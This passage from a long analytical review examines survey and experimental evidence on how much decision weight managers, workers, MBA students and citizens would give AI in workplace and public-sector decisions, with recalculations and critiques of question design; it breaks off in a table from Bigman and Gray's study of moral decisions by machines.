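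Other advisers can also offset an AI's influence if they know what it will recommend. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the personal AI will say 120. If another adviser says 80, a person who averages the two will arrive at 100, but anyone who never consults the AI will be misled. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a fixed policy of this kind, which assumed that people would weight the two recommendations equally and ignore their own first judgement. Compared with unadjusted advice, the policy reduced the average error of participants' final forecasts but did not eliminate it.

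## Managers and employees who were asked for a percentage

Some management researchers have instead asked people to state the AI's weight as a percentage. The familiar figure of about 30 percent comes from *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021), which reported five studies with 1,025 managers in total. The paper came out before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

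### What the 30 percent marks

The managers considered decisions that a human and a machine would make together, with the weight divided between them in different ways. Acceptance rose as the human's share grew to about 70 percent, then levelled off.

Average acceptance is about the same whether the machine has 10, 20 or 30 percent of the weight, and it falls once the machine has more. Thirty percent is therefore closer to a ceiling than a target. It would be a target if acceptance had peaked there, because managers would then have objected to a machine with too little weight as well as to one with too much.

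Later writers do not always distinguish the two. *Trust and AI weight* describes the result once as the weight managers are willing to accept for an AI, which fits a plateau, and elsewhere as the weight employees prefer to give it, which does not.

Managers also differed widely around that average and fell into four groups. About half wanted the human to have most of the weight and the machine some. Another 30 percent wanted no machine at all, 15 percent wanted an equal split, and 5 percent wanted the machine to dominate.

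These groups can produce a plateau even if no individual manager is indifferent. Suppose that every manager has an ideal share for the machine and likes a division less the further it lies from that ideal. Let the ideals be 0 percent for those who want no machine, 50 for those who want equality and 75 for those who want the machine to dominate, and spread the ideals of the human-majority group evenly between 0 and 50. The average gap between the machine's share and the managers' ideals is then:

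| Machine's share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, in percentage points | 24 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 51 | 76 |

The average gap hardly changes between 0 and 40 percent, because a smaller share for the machine pleases some managers about as much as it displeases others. Above 50 percent, each increase takes the share further from almost every manager's ideal, so the gap widens quickly. The ideals in this example are invented, but the group sizes are real, and they are enough to produce a flat average even though the managers disagree.

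The group sizes also limit what the managers' average ideal could be. With the same values for the other three groups, the overall average reaches 30 percent only if the human-majority group would give the machine 37.5 percent on average. If that group's average is 25 percent, the overall average is about 24 percent.

### A survey of workers in 47 countries

A much larger survey later adapted the managers' question for workers in general. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to fund it. The 32,352 respondents who had a job also answered questions about AI at work, including which of five divisions of weight they found "most acceptable for managerial decision-making activities",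 which were allocating work and resources, hiring, promotions and pay rises.

| Human's share | AI's share | Workers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 25% | 75% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 2% |

Multiplying each AI share by the proportion of workers who chose it gives the implied average:

(0 × 0.14) + (25 × 0.45) + (50 × 0.29) + (75 × 0.10) + (100 × 0.02) = 35.25 percent

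That is close to the managers' 30 percent, but the median is 25 percent, because 59 percent of workers chose 25 or less. The other 41 percent would give the AI at least half the weight. Advocates of a larger role for AI could cite that figure, and advocates of a small role could cite the median.

With more than 32,000 answers, chance would shift these percentages by only about half a point. The short list of options creates far more uncertainty. A worker whose ideal was 15 or 35 percent would probably have chosen 25. If everyone chose the option nearest their ideal, the true average could be anywhere from about 24 to 48 percent.

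Compared with the managers in the 2021 studies, these workers look readier to share decisions with an AI:

| Preferred arrangement | Managers, 2021 | Workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No machine or AI | 30% | 14% |
| Human majority | 50% | 45% |
| Equal split | 15% | 29% |
| Machine or AI majority | 5% | 12% |

One possible reason is that a manager who grants an AI 30 percent loses some of their own authority, which people in the control experiments described earlier would pay to avoid. Most workers would instead be taking the weight away from their boss. But some of the 32,352 workers were managers themselves, and the published figures combine them with everyone else. Gillespie and colleagues also found that managers were more likely than other employees to use AI at work and to trust it, which would tend to raise the managers' figure. The survey dates, wording and countries differed too,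 so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

### Who the workers were

The workers were 41 years old on average, and 53 percent were men. Of these workers, 77 percent worked for an organisation, 16 percent were self-employed and 7 percent owned a business. The last two groups, nearly a quarter of the workers, had no employer deciding their promotion or pay, and they may have answered as bosses or as members of the public.

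Gillespie and colleagues recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country, so New Zealand counts for about as much as India in the full sample. Among workers, countries where more respondents had jobs count for more. In the United Arab Emirates 89 percent had a job, compared with 50 percent in Belgium and Finland, so roughly 900 people in the Emirates answered the question about weights and roughly 500 in Belgium. The average of 35 percent describes these national samples, and the average for the world's workers could be different.

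The weight that the workforce as a whole would accept could well be lower than an online sample suggests. Online panels in emerging economies tend to contain a higher share of graduates, city dwellers, young people and affluent people than the population does. In this survey, younger workers, graduates, people with higher incomes and people with AI training were all more likely to trust AI at work. If people who trust an AI more also give it more weight, the sample will overstate the figure for the whole workforce.

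### Whether the accepted share is rising

The previous edition of the survey, published in 2023, covered 17 countries and used answers collected in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The change of countries makes it hard to tell from the two editions whether people now allow AI a larger role. Four of the original 17 were emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa), or 24 percent, compared with 17 of 47, or 36 percent, in the new edition.

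In the emerging economies, 57 percent of people trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in the advanced ones. At those rates, the change in the mix of countries alone raises the overall share who trust AI by about 2 percentage points. A pooled figure for the weight people would give AI in decisions could rise in the same way.

Gillespie and colleagues avoid the problem for many of their questions by comparing only the 17 countries that took part both times. Their comparison covers use and trust but leaves out the question about weights. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent, and the share who used it at work themselves rose from 54 to 67 percent. Average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. It fell from 5.2 to 4.7 in Brazil and from 4.2 to 3.6 in Japan, but rose from 4.1 to 4.2 in the United States. Different people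 answered each time, so these are changes in national averages, not in individuals.

Use and trust therefore moved in opposite directions. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience with chatbots has made people more aware of AI's weaknesses as well as its strengths. These trends give an organisation little reason to expect that its staff will accept a larger AI share simply because they now use AI every day.

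### MBA students with a slider

The highest averages come from the two surveys in *Trust and AI weight*, from Jinan University in Guangzhou. In the first, on recruitment, 111 respondents gave the AI an average weight of 41.7 percent. In the second, on performance appraisal, 210 respondents gave it an average of 48.6 percent. Each average has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points, so neither is compatible with a true average of 30 percent among people like these.

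The paper's abstract calls these MBA students managers, but only 56 percent of the first group and 60.5 percent of the second held managerial jobs. The rest were ordinary employees, and everyone participated for course credit. In both studies, managers gave the AI more weight than non-managers did, even though they had more authority to lose. The published correlations imply a gap of about 7 percentage points, which would put the managers alone at roughly 45 percent for recruitment and 51 percent for appraisal.

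The students are still a narrow sample. They all came from one business college, and the paper acknowledges that MBA students have similar education and ambitions. Many also knew AI fairly well. 27 percent of those in the first study and 39 percent in the second had worked with it.

Respondents gave an AI more say over appraisals than over hiring, but the difference may not be due to the task, because different people answered each question and the two groups differed in other ways. Those asked about hiring were about 37 years old on average and 77 percent were women, while those asked about appraisals were about 31 and 47 percent were women. The appraisal group also had more experience with AI and trusted it slightly more. A firm comparison between tasks would need the same people to answer both questions, or people to be assigned to a question at random.

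Individual answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 16 points for recruitment and 21 for appraisal. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the appraisal group chose between 28 and 69 percent, and roughly a fifth chose less than 30. If the students' answers were sorted into the global survey's five options, 45 to 50 percent would fall under the equal split, compared with 29 percent of the workers.

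### Trust and the weight people give

Both Jinan studies measured trust in AI on a six-point scale, and in both, people who trusted AI more gave it more weight. The correlation was 0.55 for recruitment and 0.56 for appraisal, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Respondents who scored one point higher on trust gave the AI about 11 to 13 percentage points more weight. Trust accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in the weight people gave the AI.

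*Trust and AI weight* argues that people who trust AI give it more weight partly because trust makes them more willing to work with it. In the appraisal study, one extra point of trust was associated with 7.7 more points of weight directly and another 3 to 5 points through willingness. The figures fit that account, but a survey taken at one moment cannot establish the order of events. People who have already decided to give an AI a large role might report more trust to be consistent.

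The wording and order of the questions probably strengthened the link. One of the three trust items asked how likely respondents were to accept decision-making advice from AI, which is close to asking how much weight they would give it. Respondents also answered the questions on trust and collaboration just before they moved the slider, so those answers were fresh in their minds.

The appraisal study also measured how much free will people attributed to AI, with statements such as "AI has the ability to make decisions". The paper had predicted that an AI that seemed to have free will would unsettle people. Consistent with this, trust was somewhat less strongly linked to willingness to collaborate among respondents who saw a lot of free will in AI. But even if seeing AI as an independent agent made them uneasy, they gave it more weight overall on the slider. The correlation between perceived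 free will and weight was 0.54, almost as high as for trust. These respondents may have reasoned that an AI should have a share in a decision only if it can make decisions.

### Why the students gave more than 30 percent

The 50–50 worked example in the instructions may have pushed the students' answers up. People's numerical answers often drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and the example contained the only percentages in the instructions. It may also have suggested that an equal split was normal.

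Suppose that the students would otherwise have averaged 30 percent, and that some of them copied the 50. To produce the recruitment average, 58 percent of them would have had to copy it, which is conceivable, but the appraisal average would have required about 93 percent. If 93 percent of the answers had been exactly 50, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 13 points, even if the remaining students had all chosen 0 or 100, whereas the actual figure was 21. Anchoring may have raised both averages, but copying alone can't have raised the appraisal average from 30 to 48.6.

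Differences between countries could also explain the gap. In the global survey, trust in AI at work averaged 5.2 out of 7 in China, compared with 4.3 across the 17 countries that took part in both editions. If trust affects weight between countries as it does between the Jinan students, people in China should give AI 9 or 10 percentage points more weight than the average elsewhere. Adding that to the workers' 35 percent gives about 45 percent, midway between the two Jinan results. The calculation is rough because it treats two different trust scales as equivalent and assumes that a pattern found between students also holds between countries. Still, it suggests that where the students live could account for a large part of the gap, even if the example had no effect.

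By the same calculation, the fall in trust since 2022 would have lowered the accepted share in those 17 countries by only about 2 percentage points. Differences between countries seem to matter much more than changes over those two years.

The scenario may also have raised the percentage respondents gave the AI. It presented the AI agent as a colleague, and respondents who accepted that premise might have found it odd to give a colleague almost no weight. It also defined AI agents as graphically displayed entities representing imaginary characters or real humans, which sounds more like an animated figure on a screen than a program that ranks applicants.

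### What the form of the question does to the answer

Set out together, the three sources differ in much more than their percentages:

| Source | Respondents | What they were asked | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haesevoets and colleagues | 1,025 managers | How acceptable different divisions are | Acceptance level up to about 30%, then falling |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 32,352 workers | Which of five divisions is most acceptable | 25% the most common choice, 35% the implied average |
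| *Trust and AI weight*, recruitment | 111 MBA students | What weight they would expect AI to have | 41.7% on average |
| *Trust and AI weight*, appraisal | 210 MBA students | What weight they would expect AI to have | 48.6% on average |

A manager who accepts any AI share up to 30 percent could give different numbers depending on how the question is asked. Asked how acceptable various divisions are, the manager would approve of 10, 20 and 30 percent alike. Given the five options, the manager could answer 0 or 25. With a slider and the word "expect", the manager might answer 45, believing that companies will give AI a larger role whether managers like it or not.

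Respondents also infer from fixed options what range the researchers consider reasonable. The five options in the global survey run evenly from all human to all AI, with an equal split in the middle, and people without a firm view often choose the middle of a list. A list of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent would have made 20 the middle, ruled out an equal split, and almost certainly produced a lower average from the same people.

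A slider removes the list, but it asks for a precision that respondents may not have. Few people can have a settled opinion on whether an AI should hold 41 or 42 percent of a hiring decision. *Trust and AI weight* acknowledges that a single slider answer may be unreliable. The two comprehension questions asked students what their role was and whether their partner was an AI or a human, so a student could pass both without understanding how the weights would combine the scores.

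All of these questions are also hypothetical, and they leave out facts that a real decision-maker would want, such as the error rates of the AI and the human. Respondents must assume their own. Someone who imagines a system that outperforms most interviewers may give a different percentage from someone who imagines a chatbot that invents facts, even if they agree completely about how much weight an accurate adviser deserves. The advice experiments showed that the description of an adviser strongly affects how much weight people give it, and there is no reason to expect the percentages in these surveys to be unaffected.

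Four in five people told Gillespie and colleagues that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its operator adopted safeguards such as monitoring its reliability and keeping a human accountable for it. The question about weights specified no safeguards. A worker who chose 25 percent might accept 50 percent if employees could appeal, or refuse any share if they could not.

The global survey also covered different kinds of decisions in a single question. A worker might let an AI draw up half of the weekly rota but give it no say over promotions, yet the question allowed only one answer for both. Choosing 25 percent would be a compromise that matched neither view. If many workers answered this way, the 75–25 split would be popular partly because the question mixed different tasks.

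Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. The Jinan students used the slider after saying how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to collaborate with it. Workers in the global survey answered the questions about their jobs after long sections on AI's risks and benefits and on how governments should regulate it. The first order seems more likely than the second to encourage people to give AI more weight, although neither study tested this by varying the order.

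A fairly simple experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would randomly assign managers to see a worked example that gives the AI 10, 30 or 50 percent, and have half of each group answer with a slider and the other half from a list. If the average answers followed the example, organisations would have good reason to distrust any single figure. If they stayed close to 30 percent in every group, the original result would be much stronger.

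The two later projects borrowed from Haesevoets and colleagues but were not replications in that sense, because one studied workers of all kinds and the other MBA students, instead of managers, and both changed the form of the question. They support the broad finding that most people want an AI to have some weight and a human to have at least as much. They support the 30 percent figure much less strongly, since their averages range from 35 to 49 percent. The Ghent group has since asked citizens similar questions about public-sector decisions.

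### Stated shares and what employees do at work

The global survey also asked employees how they use AI in their own jobs, and their answers fit poorly with a preference for human control. Forty-nine percent said they had at least sometimes relied on AI to do a task rather than learn to do it themselves, 48 percent had used AI rather than involve other people, and 43 percent had felt unable to complete their work without it. Two in three said they had at least occasionally relied on AI output without evaluating it.

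These answers concern everyday tasks, while the question about weights concerned decisions over people's pay and careers. Someone could consistently let an AI draft their emails and object to it choosing who gets promoted. But managers write appraisals and compare candidates with the same tools they use for everyday tasks. A manager who asks a chatbot to assess an employee and copies the assessment into the form unread has given the AI all of the weight in that judgement, even if they would have chosen the 75–25 split in a survey.

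An employer may not notice when a manager's score comes from a chatbot. Gillespie and colleagues report that more than half of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI at work or had presented its output as their own. Suppose a company gives a manager 75 percent of the weight in an appraisal and its own AI system 25 percent. If the manager submits a chatbot's score, the human contributes nothing to the result, but the company's records still show a human majority.

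## Citizens on the weight of AI in public decisions

A public body's decisions bind people outside the organisation, who can claim a say in how it governs them. Researchers studying AI's share in these decisions therefore have to compare it with several kinds of people, not only with managers. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), by Haesevoets, Verschuere, Van Severen and Roets of the Ghent group, reports three such studies of how UK respondents saw the roles of politicians, citizens, human experts and AI.

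Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than any of the three human groups. They preferred it to advise those groups rather than decide alone, but did not want to exclude it entirely. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a similar preference in the UK and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to it.

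### Dividing the weight among four groups

AI's share in a four-way division depends on who else is on the list, so it means something different from its share in the managers' 70–30 split between a human and a machine. A respondent might give experts 35 percent of the weight, citizens 30, politicians 25 and AI 10. If only politicians and AI were deciding, and the respondent kept their relative weights the same, AI would have 10 parts out of 35, or about 29 percent. If only experts and AI were deciding, it would have 10 out of 45, or about 22 percent.

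The share that counts as equal also depends on the number of parties. Someone who gives AI 25 percent in a four-way division treats it as the equal of each human group, while someone who gives it 25 percent against a single human gives it a third of the human's weight. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of people would approve of decisions weighted 75 percent to politicians and 25 percent to AI. In the global survey, 45 percent of workers chose the same division as the most acceptable. But the two results are hard to compare, because a person can approve of one division and still prefer another.

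When there are more than two participants, a small share can also decide the outcome. If a human and an AI vote yes or no with weights of 90 and 10, the human always wins. In the four-way example, the AI's 10 percent can't change the result either, because any two of the human groups together have more than half the weight. But if the human weights were divided differently, with 45 percent for experts, 25 for citizens and 20 for politicians, the AI's 10 percent would decide every case in which citizens and politicians both opposed the experts.

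### Where people see a use for AI

*People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) provides a baseline of people's preferences about human decision-makers, without AI. The study found that people wanted all three groups involved, with citizens having the most influence on ideological issues and experts having the most on technical ones.

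The Ghent studies also examined what each group adds to a decision's legitimacy, which political scientists divide into three parts. Input legitimacy is about whether the people affected had a say, throughput legitimacy is about whether the process was fair and open, and output legitimacy is about whether the results are good. In the study without AI, people thought that citizens contributed most to input legitimacy, that experts contributed most to output legitimacy, and that politicians contributed least to all three.

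In the 2024 studies, people thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than any of the human groups. They thought that AI, like experts, contributed more through results than through participation or process. Respondents also found AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological charge. People already want experts to lead most of these decisions, so AI is most acceptable where it has the strongest human alternative. The 2024 study cited in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* similarly found that people were more willing to give AI some weight in technical tasks but still preferred to defer to experts.

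Dissatisfaction with politicians doesn't seem to create much demand for AI either. Politicians had the lowest legitimacy ratings of the three human groups, yet respondents in the 2024 studies wanted AI to have less weight than politicians.

Support also varies by public service. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports an Opinium poll of more than 2,000 UK adults. In the poll, 41 percent thought AI was dangerous and should stay out of the public sector, while 29 percent wanted it widely adopted. According to Nesta, a British innovation charity, more people supported than opposed AI in transport (37 to 25 percent) and healthcare (38 to 31), but more opposed than supported it in policing and criminal justice (38 to 28) and social care (34 to 29).

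Those questions were about whole services, and people may judge a particular tool quite differently. In separate research by Nesta, participants learned about and discussed specific tools, and 83 percent felt positively about social workers using AI to take notes. A note-taking tool has no formal weight in a decision about someone's care, so people could support it and still oppose AI deciding who receives care.

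### An EU budget and sites for wind turbines

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) measured legitimacy without asking for a percentage. They showed 572 members of a German online panel the same EU budget and varied only the account of who had decided it. One group read that politicians in EU institutions had set the budget, a second that an AI system had set it alone, and a third that an AI system had proposed it and politicians had then passed it. The text made clear that both AI procedures were hypothetical.

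The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians alone. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could easily explain.

| What participants rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | −0.07* |
| Likelihood of reaching the budget's goals (output) | −0.22 | −0.08* |
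| Acceptance of the budget (output) | −0.35 | +0.03* |

Participants rated the AI-only procedure lower than the politicians' own procedure on every measure, although both produced the same budget. When AI was involved but politicians had the final decision, only the rating for participation was clearly lower. That rating was already low for the politicians' own procedure, at 1.9 out of 5.

The results do not establish that people found the hybrid procedure as fair as the human one. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the hybrid procedure's true fairness rating could be anywhere from about a quarter of a point below the human one's to slightly above it. The panel's unpaid volunteers were also unlike the general public, as nearly 60 percent had been through higher education.

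A later experiment used a larger sample with quotas for age, gender and education. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 people in Germany in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. In the hybrid version, an AI system proposed sites using technical, geographical and population data, including data on local acceptance. In the human version, a citizens' council made the first selection. A regional authority gave final approval in both versions.

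The human version scored 0.23 points higher for participation. The two versions differed by 0.06 points or less on fairness, reaching the goals and acceptance of the decision. The margins of error were about half as wide as in the EU experiment, so the human version is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about 0.17 points on any of these three measures.

The human version also gave citizens a council, so the gap in participation can't be attributed to AI alone. Lünich and colleagues point out that German planners don't routinely use such councils, and that the gap might have been smaller if the study had compared the AI with an ordinary administrative procedure. A council could also use an AI's site analysis, but neither version combined the two.

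Similar averages can also hide disagreement. People who trusted AI and people who distrusted it differed more in their ratings of fairness and acceptance in the hybrid version, where AI proposed the sites, than in the human one. Opinions about wind power mattered far more than the procedure did. Each extra point of support for wind power was associated with 0.88 more points of acceptance of the decision, while acceptance differed by 0.06 points between the two procedures.

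Half of the participants also read a statement by Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, that described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. Lünich and colleagues wanted to know whether a security threat would make people more willing to accept AI because they needed quick results, or less willing because they wanted someone to hold responsible. The statement had no detectable effect. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already caused an energy crisis, and even participants who hadn't read the statement thought security played some part in the decision.

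People are much less favourable to AI in politics when asked about it in general terms. Lünich and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which only about 15 percent favoured using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people may be sceptical of the general idea but judge a specific proposal more practically. The survey respondents may also have imagined an AI that replaces politicians, whereas the wind experiment left the final decision with a public authority.

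### When accuracy and cost compete with the AI's share

The EU and wind experiments varied who made a decision but didn't tell participants how well the AI worked or what it cost. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) varied all three. In December 2019, the researchers showed a panel of 2,143 UK residents pairs of systems for processing permit applications and asked which of each pair they preferred. The algorithm made 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the decision. Because the researchers varied every feature at random, they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a system.

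One task concerned work visas. The others concerned parking permits, which officials granted either by location, with little discretion, or by need and caring responsibilities, with a lot. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking by location | Parking by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
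| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm are unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

People cared much more about accuracy, cost and appeals than about the human share of the decision. The figures imply that a visa system with a 99 percent accurate algorithm and no human share would beat an otherwise identical system with an 80 percent accurate algorithm and a 75 percent human share by about 14 points.

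Support also fell gradually as the algorithm's share rose. Compared with a visa system in which the algorithm made the whole decision, support was 1, 3 and 4 points higher when its share was 75, 50 and 25 percent. Support fell by only about one point between 25 and 50 percent, where a firm limit near 30 percent should have caused a sharp drop. The managers' acceptance of a machine declined once its share passed 30 percent, but they judged the share without having to trade it against accuracy or cost.

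For parking permits based on need, people seemed to like a 25 percent human share best, which raised support by 4 points over no human share. Horvath and colleagues describe this as a preference for capping human involvement. The evidence for a cap is weak, because the result passed only a lenient statistical test and the experiment compared nine human shares across the three tasks. The result does suggest that people may not want more human judgement when officials have wide discretion over who deserves a permit.

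Horvath and colleagues also found little evidence that a larger human share in the decision made people more forgiving of a system's faults, such as inaccuracy or secrecy, though they had expected it to. The main exception was parking permits by location, where high costs put people off less when humans had a 75 percent share, perhaps because people expect to pay more for an official's time.

The size of each effect depends partly on the values the researchers chose. If the costs had been £10 and £12, cost would surely have mattered less. The algorithm's share varied across most of its possible range, so a narrow range can't explain its weak effect. But every system used an algorithm, so the experiment does not show how many people would prefer an entirely human process.

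### Whether a human in the process reassures people

In the EU experiment, putting politicians in charge of the final decision removed nearly all of the penalty in fairness and acceptance. In the permit experiment, raising the human share from zero to 75 percent barely changed people's choices. Both experiments studied hybrid decisions but varied the human role in different ways.

Participants in the EU experiment rated the hybrid procedure's automation at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for AI alone and 2.11 for politicians alone. They accepted the budget anyway, perhaps because elected politicians could still reject it. In the permit experiment, even the system with a 100 percent algorithm share had an administrator who "processes the application". Respondents may have assumed that the administrator would catch serious errors and seen little benefit in giving that person a larger share.

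If that is right, people care more about whether someone accountable can stop a bad decision than about how much weight the AI gets. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove it. They took place in different countries, and parking permits involve much lower stakes than a continental budget. A direct test would use a single task and independently vary the AI's weight and the human's right to reject its decision.

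*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* reports interviews with 20 people who saw a prototype of an AI-enabled welfare service. They were generally positive about it. Human involvement reassured them, as did openness about the process, the data and the model's logic. They also had high trust in government, which may have made them more willing to believe that the humans would do their job.

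Lünich and colleagues cite two further studies with conflicting findings on fairness. Nagtegaal (2021) found that in highly complex situations, people thought a combination of humans and algorithms was fairer than either alone, but Newman and colleagues (2020) found that people rated human decisions as fairer than hybrid ones. The type of decision probably explains part of the conflict. The label "hybrid" also covers very different arrangements, from an official who rewrites an AI's draft to one who approves hundreds of its recommendations a day.

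### What changes people's minds

Citizens' views also depend on what they have just read. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested this with 1,201 people in the UK. Each participant read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and decisions about bail. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, others had AI doing it with clear benefits, and the rest described those benefits along with one of three risks: that the state would become dependent on AI and lose its own expertise, that people could not effectively challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could properly examine how it reached them.

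Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. When people also read about a risk, that sense rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below the level for human administration. Between 66 and 71 percent of those who had read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

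Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government may gain trust when AI speeds up its services, then lose it as wider use makes people aware of the risks. Their experiment supports the idea but cannot show it happening over time, because participants answered immediately after reading. The risks were also hypothetical, and a government could reduce some of them, for example by keeping enough trained staff to take over from the AI or by guaranteeing a right of appeal. In the permit experiment, a right of appeal mattered far more than the human share.

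The comparison may also have been harder on AI than on people, because the risk texts warned of opaque and unaccountable AI, while the human version described how officials currently work without warning about their failings. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* shows why this could matter. In a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, researchers asked how likely respondents thought they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring, and varied which question came first. Respondents asked about AI first were more worried about human recruiters, and those asked about human recruiters first were less worried about AI.

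King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use of AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 American workers did paid online tasks for either a human manager or an algorithmic "boss". The tasks also exposed some of them to positive or negative information about AI. Weeks later, having worked for an algorithm had little effect on their views on AI in public decisions, even though the assignments were designed to suit some workers' preferences and go against others'. Information changed their views, even when it conflicted with their earlier opinions or experience.

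Workers may have seen little connection between an algorithm that assigns online tasks and one that helps to decide on bail or benefits. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that direct experience of an AI welfare decision, especially a wrong one, could have a stronger effect. It does give governments a reason to doubt that encountering AI at work will alone make people comfortable with it in public decisions.

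*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study of government AI projects in which general information about ethical AI hardly affected citizens' trust or their support for the policy. Their existing views about privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better. The texts that Wuttke and colleagues used may have had such large effects because they were more specific, describing what could go wrong with a particular service.

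A government that wants to set the AI's weight by asking the public would have to decide what to tell people before asking them. In the Opinium survey, 52 percent said that the public should be consulted before AI enters public services, and only one in five would leave the decision to experts. If the consultation papers described only faster tax refunds, people would probably accept a larger role for AI than if the papers also explained how hard it might be to return the work to human staff.

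## Fair division, moral choices and decisions about life and death

Governments and employers also decide how to share out money, and experimenters can test such decisions with real cash. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had people earn money and then choose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute it.

### Choosing who divides the money

The experiment had 192 players, nearly all students, and about 20 human decision-makers. Players earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (an intelligence-test puzzle). They then met in pairs, saw what both had earned, and each chose who should redistribute the tokens. If they disagreed, one player's choice was picked at random. Every player did this six times with different partners and was paid for one of the six results. The average payment was €8.72.

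The human was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people had said how they would divide each possible set of earnings, and it chose each division with a probability equal to the share of people who had chosen it. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 percent of those surveyed left the tokens alone and 22 percent split them equally, so the algorithm had a 76 percent chance of leaving them alone and a 22 percent chance of splitting them equally. Players knew that the algorithm followed patterns in a survey about fairness, but not how.

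The 78 players made six choices each and picked the algorithm in 63.25 percent of them. This figure is a share of choices, not of people. Even if every player had chosen the same way all six times, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, which would still leave the algorithm with a majority. The figure is also not a decision weight, because players could not ask for a mixture of the algorithm and the alternative.

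Chugunova and Luhan had expected players to choose the algorithm mainly when a human might be biased. At the start, they had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings. For 114 other players, they revealed these picks to the pair and to the human decision-maker, who could then favour the player with the same taste. Earlier research had shown that such trivial similarities can lead people to discriminate. These players chose the algorithm 63.89 percent of the time, almost the same as before. That figure was also nearly the same whether the human had the same taste as the player, the partner, or both.

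Players preferred the algorithm but rated its decisions slightly lower. On seven-point scales, each player rated human decisions on average about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction, after adjusting for what the decision was. This gap is less certain than the preference for the algorithm. The gap fell to 0.17 points for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness in a wider analysis that included people who had no choice of decision-maker, and chance could explain both.

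The content of the decision mattered more. A decision that followed no consistent principle was rated 1.38 points less fair. An example would be splitting what players earned by effort but leaving their coin-toss winnings untouched, since few ideas of fairness protect winnings from luck but not earnings from work. The algorithm handled each task separately, so 13 percent of its decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3 percent of the humans'. The extra inconsistency would have lowered its average fairness rating by roughly another 0.14 points. Chugunova and Luhan expect a more consistent algorithm to overcome the drop in satisfaction, but the quarter-point gap remained after they had accounted for inconsistency.

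Players chose a decision-maker before they knew what it would do, and rated the decision after seeing who gained and who lost. Someone may reasonably prefer a rule based on hundreds of opinions to one stranger's judgement and still dislike the result. Players who got the decision-maker they had chosen were no happier with its decisions. A staff vote to let an AI distribute bonuses would therefore be weak evidence of how staff will feel when the bonuses arrive.

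### Machines that decide about parole, surgery and war

In nine studies from 2018, people were much less willing to let a machine decide. For *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked online participants in the United States and Canada to read about a decision that either a human or a machine would make, and to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make it.

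| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

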